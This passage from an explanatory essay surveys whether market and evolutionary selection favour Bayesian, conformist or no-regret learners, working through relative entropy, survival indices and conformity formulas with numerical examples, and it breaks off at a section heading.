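# Whether selection favours Bayesian or conformist learners, and what follows for populations of AI systems

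## Bayesian updating, conformity and selection: the basic ideas

Traders with bad forecasts lose money to traders with better ones, firms that misjudge their customers go out of business, and animals that learn a poor foraging technique leave fewer offspring. Economists, anthropologists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of this kind of selection to find out which ways of forming beliefs persist in the long run. The same question arises for AI systems, because developers copy, retrain or retire them according to how well they perform.

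A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and revises them by a fixed rule as data come in. A conformist learner relies on what most others do or believe. Bayes' rule guarantees good use of evidence only relative to the learner's own starting assumptions, so selection need not favour Bayesians, even though the rule is the standard account of how to use evidence well. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey of which traders markets favour, Blume and Easley (2008) point out that a trader can satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, and so count as a Bayesian, while holding wrong beliefs. Selection acts on results, so a trader who copies a good forecast from a neighbour makes as much money as one who calculates it. The neighbours' beliefs are also evidence, often easier to get than anything a learner could gather alone, so a learner who ignores them loses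 useful information.

### A Bayesian update with numbers

Suppose a trader watches a share that goes either up or down each day, and considers just two hypotheses: the chance of an up day is 50%, or it is 80%. The trader starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are the prior. Then the share goes up. Under Bayes' rule the trader multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance that hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

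new probability of h = (old probability of h × chance of the data under h) ÷ (sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

For the 50% hypothesis the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and for the 80% hypothesis it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Dividing each by their sum, 0.65, gives probabilities of 0.385 and 0.615. The trader's forecast for tomorrow is the average of the two hypotheses weighted by these probabilities, so it rises from 65% to about 68.5%. A down day tomorrow would lower the probability of the 80% hypothesis to about 0.39, below its starting value of 0.5, and raise that of the 50% hypothesis to about 0.61.

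The support of a prior is the set of hypotheses the learner treats as possible. Every hypothesis outside it has probability zero, and because updating only multiplies that zero, no amount of data can raise it. If the share really goes up on 60% of days, our trader faces misspecification, which means that the true process is not among the hypotheses. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) restates the standard result that the learner's probability concentrates on whichever hypothesis in the support is closest to the truth. Here that is the 50% hypothesis, so the trader becomes almost certain of it, and more data will not correct the error. A prior spread over every value between 0 and 1 would include 60%, but the trader would learn more slowly. The error shrinks exponentially when the prior covers a short list that contains the truth, but only about as fast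 as (log T)/T after T days when it covers the whole continuum.

### Four things that go by the name of conformity

The term "conformity" is used less consistently. Solomon Asch used it in the 1950s for people who abandon their own judgement when a majority disagrees with them, as Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues (2022) recount in *Conformity in mate choice*. Researchers have since given it several other meanings, often incompatible ones, as Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) complain in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*. Four of these meanings matter for selection and have quite different consequences.

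The baseline is random copying, in which each learner picks one member of the population at random and does what that member does. If 60% of the population has some behaviour, a learner adopts it with probability 60%, so the share in the next generation is also 60% on average. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, call this unbiased transmission. Random copying can be mistaken for conformity because most of these learners adopt the majority behaviour.

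Students of cultural evolution, the spread of behaviours and beliefs through social learning, reserve the word for something stronger. Their conformist adopts the majority behaviour with a probability higher than the majority's share. The standard formula comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*:

p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is the share of the population with the behaviour, p′ is the share after one round of learning, and D is the strength of the bias. In the model, each learner looks at three others. If all three agree, the learner copies them. If only two agree, the learner sides with them with probability 2/3 + D/3, the rule set out in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*. When D = 0, this probability is 2/3, the same as if the learner copied one of the three at random. When D = 1, the learner always sides with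 the majority.

Eriksson, Cownden and Strimling derive the D = 1 case directly in *Social learning may lead to population level conformity* (2017). When 60% have the behaviour, the chance that all three observed individuals have it is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The chance that at least two have it is therefore 0.648, so a 60% majority grows to 64.8% in one round. Three more rounds take it to 71.6%, 80.3% and 89.9%. A 40% minority falls to 35.2% in one round, and a behaviour that exactly half have stays at half. The formula does not depend on whether the behaviour is good.

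*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* models conformity with another formula, which raises each behaviour's share to a power f before comparing the shares. Setting f = 1 gives random copying. With two behaviours and f = 2, a behaviour with a 60% share has a 69% chance of being copied. Even at f = 1.1, the behaviour that starts out more common eventually takes over.

Copying the successful differs from following the crowd, though writers on social influence easily confuse the two. *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory* (McElreath, Bell and colleagues, 2008) gives its simplest form as p′ = p + p(1 − p)b, where p is now the share with the better-paying behaviour and b measures how strongly learners respond to payoffs. The two rules have opposite effects when the better behaviour is rare. If 10% of the population has it, one round of payoff-biased copying with b = 0.5 raises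 the share to 14.5%, while one round of majority copying with D = 1 cuts it to 2.8%. But to copy success, learners need to see how well others are doing, and they can pick up useless habits that successful individuals happen to have.

The last sense concerns how a learner interprets its own evidence. Innocenti and Rozzi (2025), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection*, model agents who receive private news and must decide how far to trust it. Their conformists choose the interpretation that leaves their belief closest to the population's average belief, called the anchor. For example, suppose an investor is 70% confident that a firm is doing well, the market average is 60%, and good news arrives. The investor can treat the news as weak evidence, correct 55% of the time, or as strong evidence, correct 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives 74% if the evidence is weak and 90% if it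 is strong, so a conformist treats it as weak because 74% is closer to 60%. If such news is in fact correct 70% of the time, an investor who knew this would move to 84%.

Calling that conformist un-Bayesian without qualification would be misleading, because the investor updates on private news by Bayes' rule and only the weight on the news shifts towards the crowd's. When a paper in this literature uses "conformist" without explanation, it is worth checking whether the term means majority copying or this kind of weighting.

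### Why behaviour does not reveal the rule

A Bayesian may also follow the crowd. Nöbel and colleagues give the example of durian, a foul-smelling fruit that is hugely popular in South-east Asia. A tourist who sees everyone eating it can infer, without any social pressure, that it tastes better than it smells.

Suppose each person's private evidence about some yes-or-no question is right 70% of the time, independently of everyone else's. Your own evidence points to no, but two others, each going on their own evidence alone, say yes. If both answers looked equally likely beforehand, each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour by 7/3 and your "no" divides them by 7/3. That leaves odds of 7 to 3, so a Bayesian in your position believes "yes" with probability 70%. If you had no private evidence and observed three such people instead, the Bayesian answer would be to side with the majority every time,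 which is the D = 1 rule. Perreault, Moya and Boyd (2012), in *A Bayesian approach to the evolution of social learning*, build a full model in which individuals combine social and non-social cues by Bayesian inference, and conclude that a conformist bias should be a universal feature of social learning. The arithmetic above assumes that the others reached their views independently. If they copied one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and a whole crowd can settle on an early mistake, which economists call an information cascade.

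It is hard to infer a learning rule from the behaviour it produces. A common test plots the chance of adopting a behaviour against its share of the population. Random copying gives a straight line and majority copying gives an S-shaped curve. Acerbi and colleagues simulated populations of 100 individuals under ten conditions and found that an S-shaped curve also fitted better than a line in two cases without any majority bias: when everyone copied at random from a small fixed group of demonstrators, and when everyone preferred one of the behaviours. *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* takes the opposite view, and Eriksson and colleagues mention follow-up research that attributed such results to artefacts of the simulations. But their own analysis adds another way the same pattern can arise. Learners who observe one individual at a time, and so never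 see a majority, can still drift towards uniformity if those nearly committed to one behaviour barely react to seeing the other.

An observer who knows nothing about a trader's prior also can't use the trader's forecasts to prove that the trader is not a Bayesian. Blume and Easley show that for any rule that turns past observations into probabilities for the next one, some prior would lead a Bayesian to issue the same forecasts. Any contest between "Bayesians" and "conformists" is between particular versions of each, and the result depends heavily on which hypotheses the Bayesian started with and whether it can use other people's beliefs as data.

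### Three kinds of selection

"Selection" also covers more than one process. In markets, wealth moves between traders, even if none of them changes their beliefs. Suppose two traders with equal wealth bet on the share from the earlier example, where one ticket pays out on an up day and another on a down day. One trader puts 80% of their wealth on "up" and the other 50%. The price of the "up" ticket settles at the wealth-weighted average of these fractions, 0.65. After an up day, the first trader's wealth is multiplied by 0.8/0.65 and the second's by 0.5/0.65, which leaves them with 61.5% and 38.5% of the total. These shares match the Bayesian's probabilities after one up day because, as Blume and Easley explain, wealth shares in a market of this sort change by the same arithmetic as a Bayesian's probabilities. The market selection hypothesis is the claim that this process leads traders with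 more accurate beliefs to dominate markets. Blume and Easley, who coined the phrase, insist that their models are not biological, since they contain no counterpart to genetic transmission.

Innocenti and Rozzi use exit with random replacement. At regular intervals, each agent may be removed, with a probability that rises with its error, from zero for the most accurate agent to one half for an agent with average error and one for the least accurate. A newcomer of random type replaces each agent removed. Success is not heritable, so a type becomes common only because its members last longer.

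In models of biological and cultural evolution, learners reproduce and their offspring inherit the learning rule. In *Model 19*, a programming tutorial on the evolution of social learning, agents pass on their learning type with a probability proportional to their fitness, and an occasional mutation switches an agent to another type. In the tutorial's demonstration run, agents who learned only by themselves had an average fitness of 1.33, and their share of the population fell from 49.4% to 46.4% after one round of reproduction. Agents who copied the more rewarding behaviour had an average fitness of 1.85, and their share rose from 16.0% to 17.7%.

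These differences affect what "winning" means. Under wealth transfer or inheritance, a small steady advantage compounds, and the better learner can end up with nearly all the wealth or make up nearly the whole population. Random replacement keeps reintroducing every type, so no type disappears permanently and the winner is only the most common one.

### Survival and relative entropy

A learner vanishes if its share of wealth or population tends to zero, and survives otherwise. A trader can vanish without ever going broke. Definitions of survival differ slightly between papers. Easley and colleagues require a survivor's share to stay above some fixed positive level in the long run, whereas Blume and Easley also count traders whose share keeps returning to such a level, however rarely.

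To predict who vanishes, economists measure how far a forecast lies from the truth by its relative entropy, the average log-probability lost by predicting with the wrong distribution in place of the true one. For true probabilities q and forecast a, it is

I(a) = Σ q × log(q / a)

summed over the possible outcomes. It is zero only if the forecast is exactly right. Go back to the share that rises on 60% of days. For the trader who forecasts 50%, the sum is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020 using natural logarithms. For the trader who forecasts 80%, it is about 0.105. This is the sense in which 50% lies "closer" to the truth, and why the misspecified Bayesian ends up there.

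If two traders both bet their forecasts, the logarithm of their wealth ratio grows each day by an average equal to the gap between their relative entropies. Over 100 days with 60 rises, the gap is 0.085, and the 50% trader's wealth grows by a factor of about 4,700 relative to the 80% trader's. A third trader who bets the true 60% gains on the 50% trader by a factor of only 7.5 over the same 100 days. Over 1,000 days with the same proportion of rises, the 60% trader gains on the 50% trader by a factor of more than 500 million.

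### Three positions

According to the work that Blume and Easley survey, Bayesians who learn the true process drive out traders who do not. This holds when traders are equally patient and the market is complete, meaning that they can bet on every possible outcome separately.

According to another line of research, robust learners beat a Bayesian whose assumptions are even slightly wrong. Easley and colleagues prove that a Bayesian whose prior leaves out the truth vanishes with probability one against a no-regret learner, one whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy in hindsight goes to zero whatever the outcomes. They also prove that a Bayesian with a finite prior that includes the truth drives the no-regret learner out.

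In Innocenti and Rozzi's simulations, conformists, who interpret their evidence in light of the average belief, make up the largest share of the population. Henrich and Boyd similarly find that, in their model, natural selection favours copying the majority across a wide range of changing environments.

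## The case that markets select accurate Bayesian learners

The argument that markets weed out bad judgement began as a defence of the claim that firms maximise profits. Critics in the 1940s had objected that managers lack the information and tools to do so. Armen Alchian replied in 1950 that firms survive by making profits, whether through reasoning or luck, and that they only need to beat their actual competitors: "As in a race, the award goes to the relatively fastest". Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953, writing that firms which happen to act like profit-maximisers gain resources and expand, while the others shrink. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the idea into finance, where Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner took it up in the 1960s. In Cootner's version, which later economists formalised, any group of traders who forecast better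 than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would carry more weight in the price, and the price would move towards the true value.

None of these arguments included a full model of the market. When economists built such models, the results went against the claim about firms. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that firms which maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely go bankrupt in finite time, because their owners withdraw any earnings above a ceiling and a long enough run of losses exhausts what remains. Blume and Easley found in 2002 that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because firms' relative profitability depends on prices, which change as capital moves between firms.

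The claim about traders has held up better. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that if the market is complete, all traders are equally patient and at least some of them forecast correctly, then every trader who survives forecasts correctly in the long run. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this result to a much wider class of economies and to traders who have to learn.

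### How accuracy turns into wealth

The result is easiest to derive in a market with one security per outcome. Each round, either A or B happens, and A has a true probability of 0.7 regardless of earlier rounds. Each security pays one unit if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise. Economists call these Arrow securities.

The traders hold fixed beliefs about the chance of A. They have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their satisfaction. They share a discount factor β, the weight they give to next round's consumption relative to this round's. Each round, a trader consumes a fraction 1 − β of their wealth and invests the rest in the two securities in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. Someone who thinks A has a 60% chance puts 60% of the investment on A, whatever the price.

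If A happens, the holders of A securities receive everything that all the traders invested that round. The price of an A security is therefore the fraction of total investment that went into A:

price of A = sum over traders of (share of wealth × belief in A)

So the price is the average belief, weighted by wealth. A trader who bought at this price ends the round, if A happens, with

new wealth = β × old wealth × belief in A ÷ price of A

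If B happens, the same formula applies with the belief in B and the price of B. Any two traders face the same price and have the same β, so both terms cancel from the ratio of their wealth:

new ratio of i's wealth to j's = old ratio × (i's probability for what happened ÷ j's probability for what happened)

Each round thus adds the log of the last bracket to the log of the wealth ratio. In the long run A happens 70% of the time, so by the law of large numbers the average addition per round approaches

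0.7 × log(i's belief in A ÷ j's belief in A) + 0.3 × log(i's belief in B ÷ j's belief in B)

This is j's relative entropy minus i's, since log(i ÷ j) equals log(truth ÷ j) minus log(truth ÷ i). If i's beliefs have the lower relative entropy, i's wealth grows exponentially relative to j's, and j vanishes with probability one. Other traders don't affect the comparison, because the price cancels out.

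If three equally rich traders give A chances of 70%, 60% and 50%, the first price is 0.6. If A happens in the first round, their wealth shares become 38.9%, 33.3% and 27.8%, and the price rises to 0.611. If B happens, the shares become 25%, 33.3% and 41.7%, so the least accurate trader is the richest after one round.

That kind of luck matters less over more rounds. The three relative entropies are 0, 0.0216 and 0.0823 per round, so after 200 rounds the expected log ratios of the accurate trader's wealth to the other two traders' are about 4.3 and 16.5. If A has happened 140 times, the accurate trader is 75 times as rich as the 60% trader and 14 million times as rich as the 50% trader, and the price is 0.699. But the 60% trader is still ahead of the accurate trader if A has happened 130 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 7%.

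### The market price as a Bayesian's forecast

Dividing each trader's new wealth by the total gives an equation for wealth shares:

new share = old share × probability the trader gave to what happened ÷ price of what happened

The price in the denominator is the sum of the same product over all traders. This is Bayes' rule again, with wealth shares in place of probabilities. A Bayesian who began by thinking 70%, 60% and 50% equally likely would therefore always give A a probability equal to its price. Blume and Easley conclude that the market is a Bayesian learner, even though none of the traders in this example learns.

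The market therefore has the same weakness as a Bayesian whose prior leaves out the truth. Without the 70% trader, the 60% trader ends up with almost all the wealth, because 60% is closer to the truth than 50%, and the price settles at 0.6. Wealth can only move towards beliefs that some trader already holds, so in this model selection never makes the price more accurate in the long run than the most accurate trader.

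This is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, which multiplies a type's share of the population by its fitness and divides by the average fitness. Here a trader's fitness is the probability they gave to what happened, and the average fitness is the price. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, derives the equation for traders with logarithmic utility and stresses that it needs no assumption about imitation or reproduction. Blume and Easley sharply criticise models of social learning that simply assume the equation, and suspect that modellers often choose it because it is already available.

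### Rational traders who lose

The traders so far divide their bets in proportion to their beliefs, because they have logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley's first paper on the subject, published in 1992, allowed each trader to follow any savings rule and portfolio rule, whether or not the rules came from optimisation. A trader who saves at the highest rate in the market and divides the savings according to the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth. Gamblers call this division the Kelly rule.

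A trader with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and enough patience does exactly that, so at least one kind of rational trader wins. But Blume and Easley report that other rational traders can lose to people whose behaviour no rational preferences would explain. Suppose a trader correctly believes that A has a 70% chance but is bolder than a logarithmic trader, with utility proportional to c^0.6, where c is consumption. When the price of A is 0.65, this trader sees a bargain and puts about 77% of their investment on A. That portfolio has a relative entropy of 0.0117, compared with 0.0056 for someone who always puts 65% on A out of habit. If both save the same fraction of their wealth, the bold trader falls behind despite having correct beliefs.

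A fit rule can therefore come from imitation or trial and error, and a rational rule need not be fit.

This seems to contradict the later theorems, in which attitudes to risk make no difference to survival. The results differ because the models treat savings differently. Bottazzi and Dindo (2014) note in *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules* that the 1992 model compares investors with fixed savings rates. Sandroni's traders, and those in the 2006 paper, choose how much to save. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bold trader facing a price of 0.65 would save about 96.9% of their wealth each round, against 95% for a logarithmic trader. The extra saving more than makes up for the overconfident-looking portfolio, so the bold trader gains on the market.

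The general argument uses marginal utility, the value to a trader of a little more consumption. In a complete market, traders can buy consumption separately for every possible history of outcomes. Each trader buys until the marginal utility of consumption in a history, multiplied by the probability they give that history and by their discount factor for its date, is proportional to the price of that consumption. All traders face the same prices. So if two traders are equally patient, and the probability the first gave to the actual history becomes tiny relative to the second's, the first trader's marginal utility must become enormous relative to the second's.

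The second trader's marginal utility cannot fall to zero, because the economy's total output limits how much they can consume, and that output is bounded. The first trader's marginal utility must therefore grow without bound, which means their consumption shrinks to zero. The shape of the utility function affects only how fast this happens.

Blume and Easley also offer a more intuitive version. If a trader is sure that A has a 60% chance, they believe that A cannot happen 70% of the time in an endless history. They would therefore sell all their consumption in histories where it does, to buy more in the ones they consider possible. When one of the histories they sold turns out to be the real one, they have nothing left to consume.

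### Patience can make up for error

When traders differ in patience, accuracy alone does not decide who survives. Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. Suppose an accurate trader believes 70% and has a discount factor of 0.95, which gives an index of log(0.95) − 0 = −0.0513. A rival believes 60% but is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.98 and an index of −0.0202 − 0.0216 = −0.0418. The rival's index is higher, so the accurate trader vanishes. If both have logarithmic utility, the rival's wealth grows relative to the accurate trader's by about 0.95% a round, or by a factor of roughly 13,000 over 1,000 rounds. The price settles at 0.6, even though one trader knew from the start that the probability was 0.7. The accurate trader would have needed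 a discount factor of at least about 0.96 to survive.

A trader's success alone doesn't show whether they forecast well or just saved a lot. The theorems about accuracy all hold patience constant.

### Bayesians who have to learn

Few traders start out knowing the truth, so the contest between learners is more interesting. If a Bayesian considers a finite list of hypotheses and one of them is true, having to learn which one reduces the Bayesian's wealth by at most a fixed factor. The Bayesian gives any history at least the prior probability of the true hypothesis multiplied by the probability that hypothesis gives to the history. With ten hypotheses that are equally likely at first, the Bayesian therefore always has at least a tenth of the wealth of a trader who began equally rich and knew the truth all along. A rival whose forecasts stay wrong by some fixed amount falls exponentially behind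 the trader who knows the truth, and therefore behind the Bayesian too.

This is why markets favour Bayesians whose priors have the truth in their support. A Bayesian whose prior excludes the truth can lose even to a no-regret learner.

Learning costs more when the hypotheses form a continuum. Suppose a learner has to estimate d unknown numbers, or parameters, and the prior covers every value they might take. Relative to a trader who knows the true values, the learner's cumulative loss of log wealth after t rounds is approximately

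(d ÷ 2) × log t

plus a term that does not grow. One parameter costs half of log t, so it reduces wealth by a factor of about √t. After 10,000 rounds that factor is about 100.

An exact calculation gives a similar result for a learner who starts by treating every chance of A between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If A happens on exactly 70% of rounds, a trader who knew the 70% figure from the start is 8.8 times as rich as the learner after 100 rounds and 87 times as rich after 10,000.

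A fixed error eventually leaves a trader further behind than learning does. After 10,000 rounds, the learner trails the trader who knows the truth by a factor of 87, while a stubborn trader who always believes 69% trails by a factor of only about 10. The learner overtakes the stubborn trader after roughly 20,000 rounds. By round 100,000, the trader who knows the truth is about 275 times as rich as the learner and 16 billion times as rich as the stubborn trader. When the competitors are nearly right, the advantage predicted by long-run results can take a very long time to appear.

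The same arithmetic applies to two Bayesians whose priors both include the truth. Suppose successive outcomes are independent. One trader estimates a single chance of A. Another allows the chance to depend on the previous outcome, so estimates one chance for rounds after an A and another for rounds after a B. Both learn the truth, but the second has an extra parameter to learn, and by round 10,000 has about a hundredth of the first trader's wealth. Blume (2011), in *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, gives the theorem that the trader with more parameters vanishes if its set of models contains the other's, the truth lies in the smaller set, both traders are equally patient, and neither prior rules out any region of its set. Any fixed difference in patience overrides this, because its effect on log wealth grows in proportion to the number of rounds, t, while the loss from an extra parameter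 grows only with log t.

The simpler trader does worse when the extra parameter is needed. Suppose instead that A has a 60% chance after an A and a 40% chance after a B. Overall A happens half the time, so the simpler trader settles on a forecast of 50% and loses about 0.020 units of log wealth per round. Over 1,000 rounds that trader loses 20 units, while learning the extra parameter reduces the other trader's log wealth by about 3.5. The simpler trader ends up poorer by a factor of roughly ten million. The total loss from an unnecessary parameter grows slowly, whereas leaving out a necessary one loses a fixed amount every round, so a trader who is unsure which world they are in has good reason to include it.

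Blume and Easley also report a result by Scott Condie on traders who hold a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and choose the portfolio that does best in the worst case. When the economy as a whole carries risk, these traders vanish in competition with accurate expected-utility traders, provided that the true distribution lies well inside their set. Without such risk they can survive, but only by holding safe portfolios that have no effect on prices.

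### Ties, and traders who learn from the price

When no trader's belief is correct, two traders can be equally wrong. Suppose A has a true chance of 50%, and two equally patient traders believe it is 40% and 60%. Their relative entropies are equal, so the log of their wealth ratio has no trend and rises and falls with the number of As minus the number of Bs. When A has occurred ten more times than B, the 60% trader is 58 times as rich as the other and the price is almost 0.6. Later, B will have occurred ten more times than A, and the price will be close to 0.4. Both traders survive, but the price keeps swinging between their beliefs.

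In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) show that having the highest survival index is necessary for survival but not sufficient. If there are at least four possible outcomes and traders differ in patience, a trader can tie for the highest index and still vanish because their beliefs lie between those of the others. At any late date, luck will have put one of the traders with more extreme beliefs far ahead. Even a trader whose beliefs are exactly right can vanish this way if they are a little less patient than the rest. Norman credits Filippo Massari with finding, in 2017, a necessary and sufficient condition for a trader to vanish.

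All these traders ignore one another's opinions. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* shows that when traders instead learn naively from market prices, the price can become more accurate than the most accurate trader. Suppose the two traders who believe 40% and 60% each now bet on a forecast halfway between their own belief and the price. If the 60% trader gets rich and pushes the price close to 0.6, that trader still forecasts about 60%, but the other now forecasts about 50%, which is the truth. Wealth then flows back to the poorer trader and the price falls. The same thing happens in reverse near 0.4, so the price tends to return to 0.5, a belief that neither trader held at the start.

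This is a kind of conformity, since each trader leans towards an average belief, and here it improves the market's forecast. The improvement depends on the two starting beliefs lying on opposite sides of the truth. If they were 60% and 70%, no mixture of them could reach the true value of 50%.

Blume and Easley deliberately left social learning out of their models to isolate the effect of wealth moving between traders. They also left it out because they thought traders in well-developed financial markets might learn from one another much more slowly than they trade. Their example of a slower market is housing in Ithaca, New York, where opinions may spread faster than houses sell. Wealth selection would then have little time to act before people changed their minds.

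### Markets where accuracy does not win

The theorems need a complete market. Blume and Easley give an example of an incomplete one in which a trader with wrong beliefs gains wealth relative to an accurate trader. The only asset doubles its owner's money every round. One trader knows this, and a second is certain that it triples the money. A third trader supplies the asset. The first two have utility proportional to the square root of consumption and a discount factor of about 0.35. With this utility function, people save more when they expect a higher return, so the accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth each round and the optimist saves three-eighths. Both earn the true return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by 50% each round. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% in round one to 2.5% in round ten.

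The optimist's mistake never costs them anything relative to the accurate trader, because this market offers no way to bet against that mistake. If traders could also trade a security that paid out only if the asset tripled, the optimist would buy it from the accurate trader, and it would never pay out. In a more elaborate version in the 2006 paper, adding the missing securities makes the optimist vanish.

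How worrying this example is depends on how traders save. Logarithmic traders save the same fraction whatever return they expect, and Sandroni pointed out that those with correct expectations keep their advantage even in incomplete markets. More cautious traders save less when they expect a higher return, so among them a pessimist would save more than an accurate trader. Incomplete markets therefore don't guarantee that accurate traders keep their advantage, but they don't favour any particular error either. Beker and Chattopadhyay found something similar in 2006 in a market with only money and one risky asset, where a patient trader with correct beliefs can vanish and beliefs do not determine who vanishes.

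Economic growth causes a different problem. The argument from marginal utility relied on an upper limit to total consumption, and a growing economy has none. In 2006 Leonid Kogan and three co-authors, and separately Hongjun Yan, analysed economies of this kind and found that traders with wrong beliefs could survive in complete markets. For utility functions in which a coefficient γ measures aversion to risk, the survival index gains an extra term:

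survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy − γ × growth rate

Suppose the economy grows by 2% a round. An accurate trader with γ = 3 has a penalty of 0.059 per round. An equally patient trader with γ = 1, who puts a probability at 60% when it is really 70%, has a penalty of 0.020 for growth and 0.022 for error. The total is only 0.041, so the less accurate trader takes over. Blume and Easley explain that this has little to do with risk, since the same thing would happen if the future were certain. A high γ also makes people want steady consumption. In a growing economy they expect to be richer later, so they consume more now and save less. If everyone has the same γ, the growth penalties cancel and accuracy decides the outcome again.

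Traders can also differ in what they know. Better information should help a trader, but trading on it moves the price, and others can learn from the price. *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information* (Mailath and Sandroni, 2000) models three types of rational trader who sometimes see a signal about the next dividend. A fourth trader with random beliefs always holds a fixed share of total wealth, which keeps prices noisy, and the amount of noise determines who survives.

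With little noise, prices eventually reveal the signal to everyone, and all three types survive. With moderate noise, prices reveal what a trader knows only while that trader is rich. A trader who sees the signal nearly every round can vanish if someone else always sees it at the same time, while a trader who sees it very rarely, but alone, survives. With heavy noise, prices reveal less and the frequency of information matters more, so the trader with rare exclusive signals can also vanish. Relying on others is therefore a workable strategy only when prices are informative.

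Traders must also judge how much weight to give a public signal. In *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, Muraviev (2012) studies traders who disagree about how informative such a signal is. In some cases, a trader who wrongly dismisses the signal as noise survives, while one who greatly overrates it vanishes, because ignoring the signal leads to a smaller forecasting error than greatly overrating it.

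Finally, the theorems assume that beliefs do not affect outcomes. Norman drops that assumption in an example with two possible outcomes, 0 and 1. One trader always gives outcome 0 a 60% chance, and the other always gives outcome 1 a 60% chance. The true chance of outcome 0 is 60% when the wealth-weighted average forecast favours it or is evenly balanced, and 40% otherwise, so the richer trader's belief is the correct one. In a run of 200 rounds that began with the first trader ahead, the lead was unstable for a while, and then the first trader took nearly all the wealth. If outcome 1 had come up at the start, the second trader would probably have won instead. A newcomer who wanted an accurate forecast would do best to copy the richer trader's.

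## The case that robust learners outlast Bayesians

The theorems that favour Bayesians assume that a Bayesian's hypotheses include the truth, which real traders can seldom be sure of. The no-regret learners that computer scientists design don't need this assumption. Easley and colleagues noticed that economists and computer scientists working on these problems rarely cite one another, and they put both kinds of learner into one complete market, where all traders bet in proportion to their forecasts.

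### Regret and wealth

Each round, a trader scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Regret after T rounds is the highest total any fixed forecast would have scored, minus the trader's total. Suppose A happens in seven rounds out of ten. The best fixed forecast is 70%, which scores −6.109. A trader who always says 60% scores −6.325, a regret of 0.216, and one who always says 50% scores −6.931, a regret of 0.823. If the two started equally rich, the 0.607 difference in regret means the 60% trader is now e^0.607, or 1.83, times as rich as the other.

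This works for any two traders after any number of rounds, because both face the same hindsight benchmark and it cancels:

log(n's wealth ÷ m's wealth) = m's regret − n's regret + log(their starting ratio)

A trader therefore survives only if their regret stays within a constant of every rival's. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm successful if its average regret per round goes to zero, a much weaker requirement. Traders with regrets of log T and 2 log T after T rounds both meet it, but after 10,000 rounds the first is 10,000 times as rich as the second.

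No trader can expect zero regret. Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has an expected regret of about half a unit when there are two outcomes, because the hindsight benchmark is fitted to random variation in the outcomes as well as to the underlying probabilities.

### The right list and the wrong list

A Bayesian learner that must find out which hypothesis on a finite list is true loses at most a fixed factor of wealth, so its regret stays within a constant of that of a trader who knew the truth all along. The best no-regret algorithms for this market guarantee that regret grows no faster than log T, where T is the number of trading periods, and simpler ones guarantee no faster than √T. A learner whose regret actually grows, however slowly, falls ever further behind the Bayesian, and its share of wealth shrinks to zero.

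Easley and colleagues simulated this with a true chance of 70%. The no-regret learner used the UCB algorithm, which favours options that have done well or have rarely been tried. Both learners considered 60%, 70% and 80%, and the Bayesian took over the market. When a Bayesian with these three hypotheses competed against one that also considered 50%, both survived. Each ends up with wealth proportional to the prior it gave the truth, which was one third for the first and one quarter for the second, so they should split the market about 57 to 43.

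The no-regret learner in such a contest may also be a Bayesian. One standard no-regret method, exponential weights, places the same bets as a Bayesian who initially treats all probabilities as equally likely. The result therefore favours a short, correct list of hypotheses over a broad prior at least as much as it favours Bayes' rule over other rules.

If the list leaves out the truth, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to T, and any no-regret learner drives it out. In another simulation the truth was again 70%, but the Bayesian considered only 80%, 90% and 30%. It still held half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds, but the UCB learner held nearly all the wealth in the second half of the million-round run. The UCB learner had an advantage the theorem doesn't require, because its own list of 70%, 90% and 30% included the truth.

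Even a Bayesian with the right list can fail by updating carelessly. Suppose a coin toss decides each round whether the learner gives the new evidence slightly too much weight and its old beliefs slightly too little, or the reverse. The errors average zero, but old evidence still fades, because multiplying the old log odds by 1 − η in one round and by 1 + η in another multiplies them by 1 − η² overall, which is less than one. With errors of 10%, old evidence typically loses half its weight in about 138 rounds, and with errors of 1%, in about 13,900. The learner never becomes certain of the truth, its bets keep reacting to recent luck, and Easley and colleagues prove that its regret grows linearly. They don't say how steeply, and with errors of 1% the learner retains so much old evidence that the loss per round may be tiny.

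Small errors can do more damage when people learn from one another. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, give the example of consumers who judge a new product's safety partly from earlier consumers' choices. Later choices reveal less and less private information, because people increasingly rely on the choices before theirs. If consumers even slightly underestimate other people's tolerance for risk, they all end up confident that the product is as safe as possible, however safe it actually is. Learners don't compete in this model, so it is evidence only about their accuracy.

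### How long a slightly wrong Bayesian lasts

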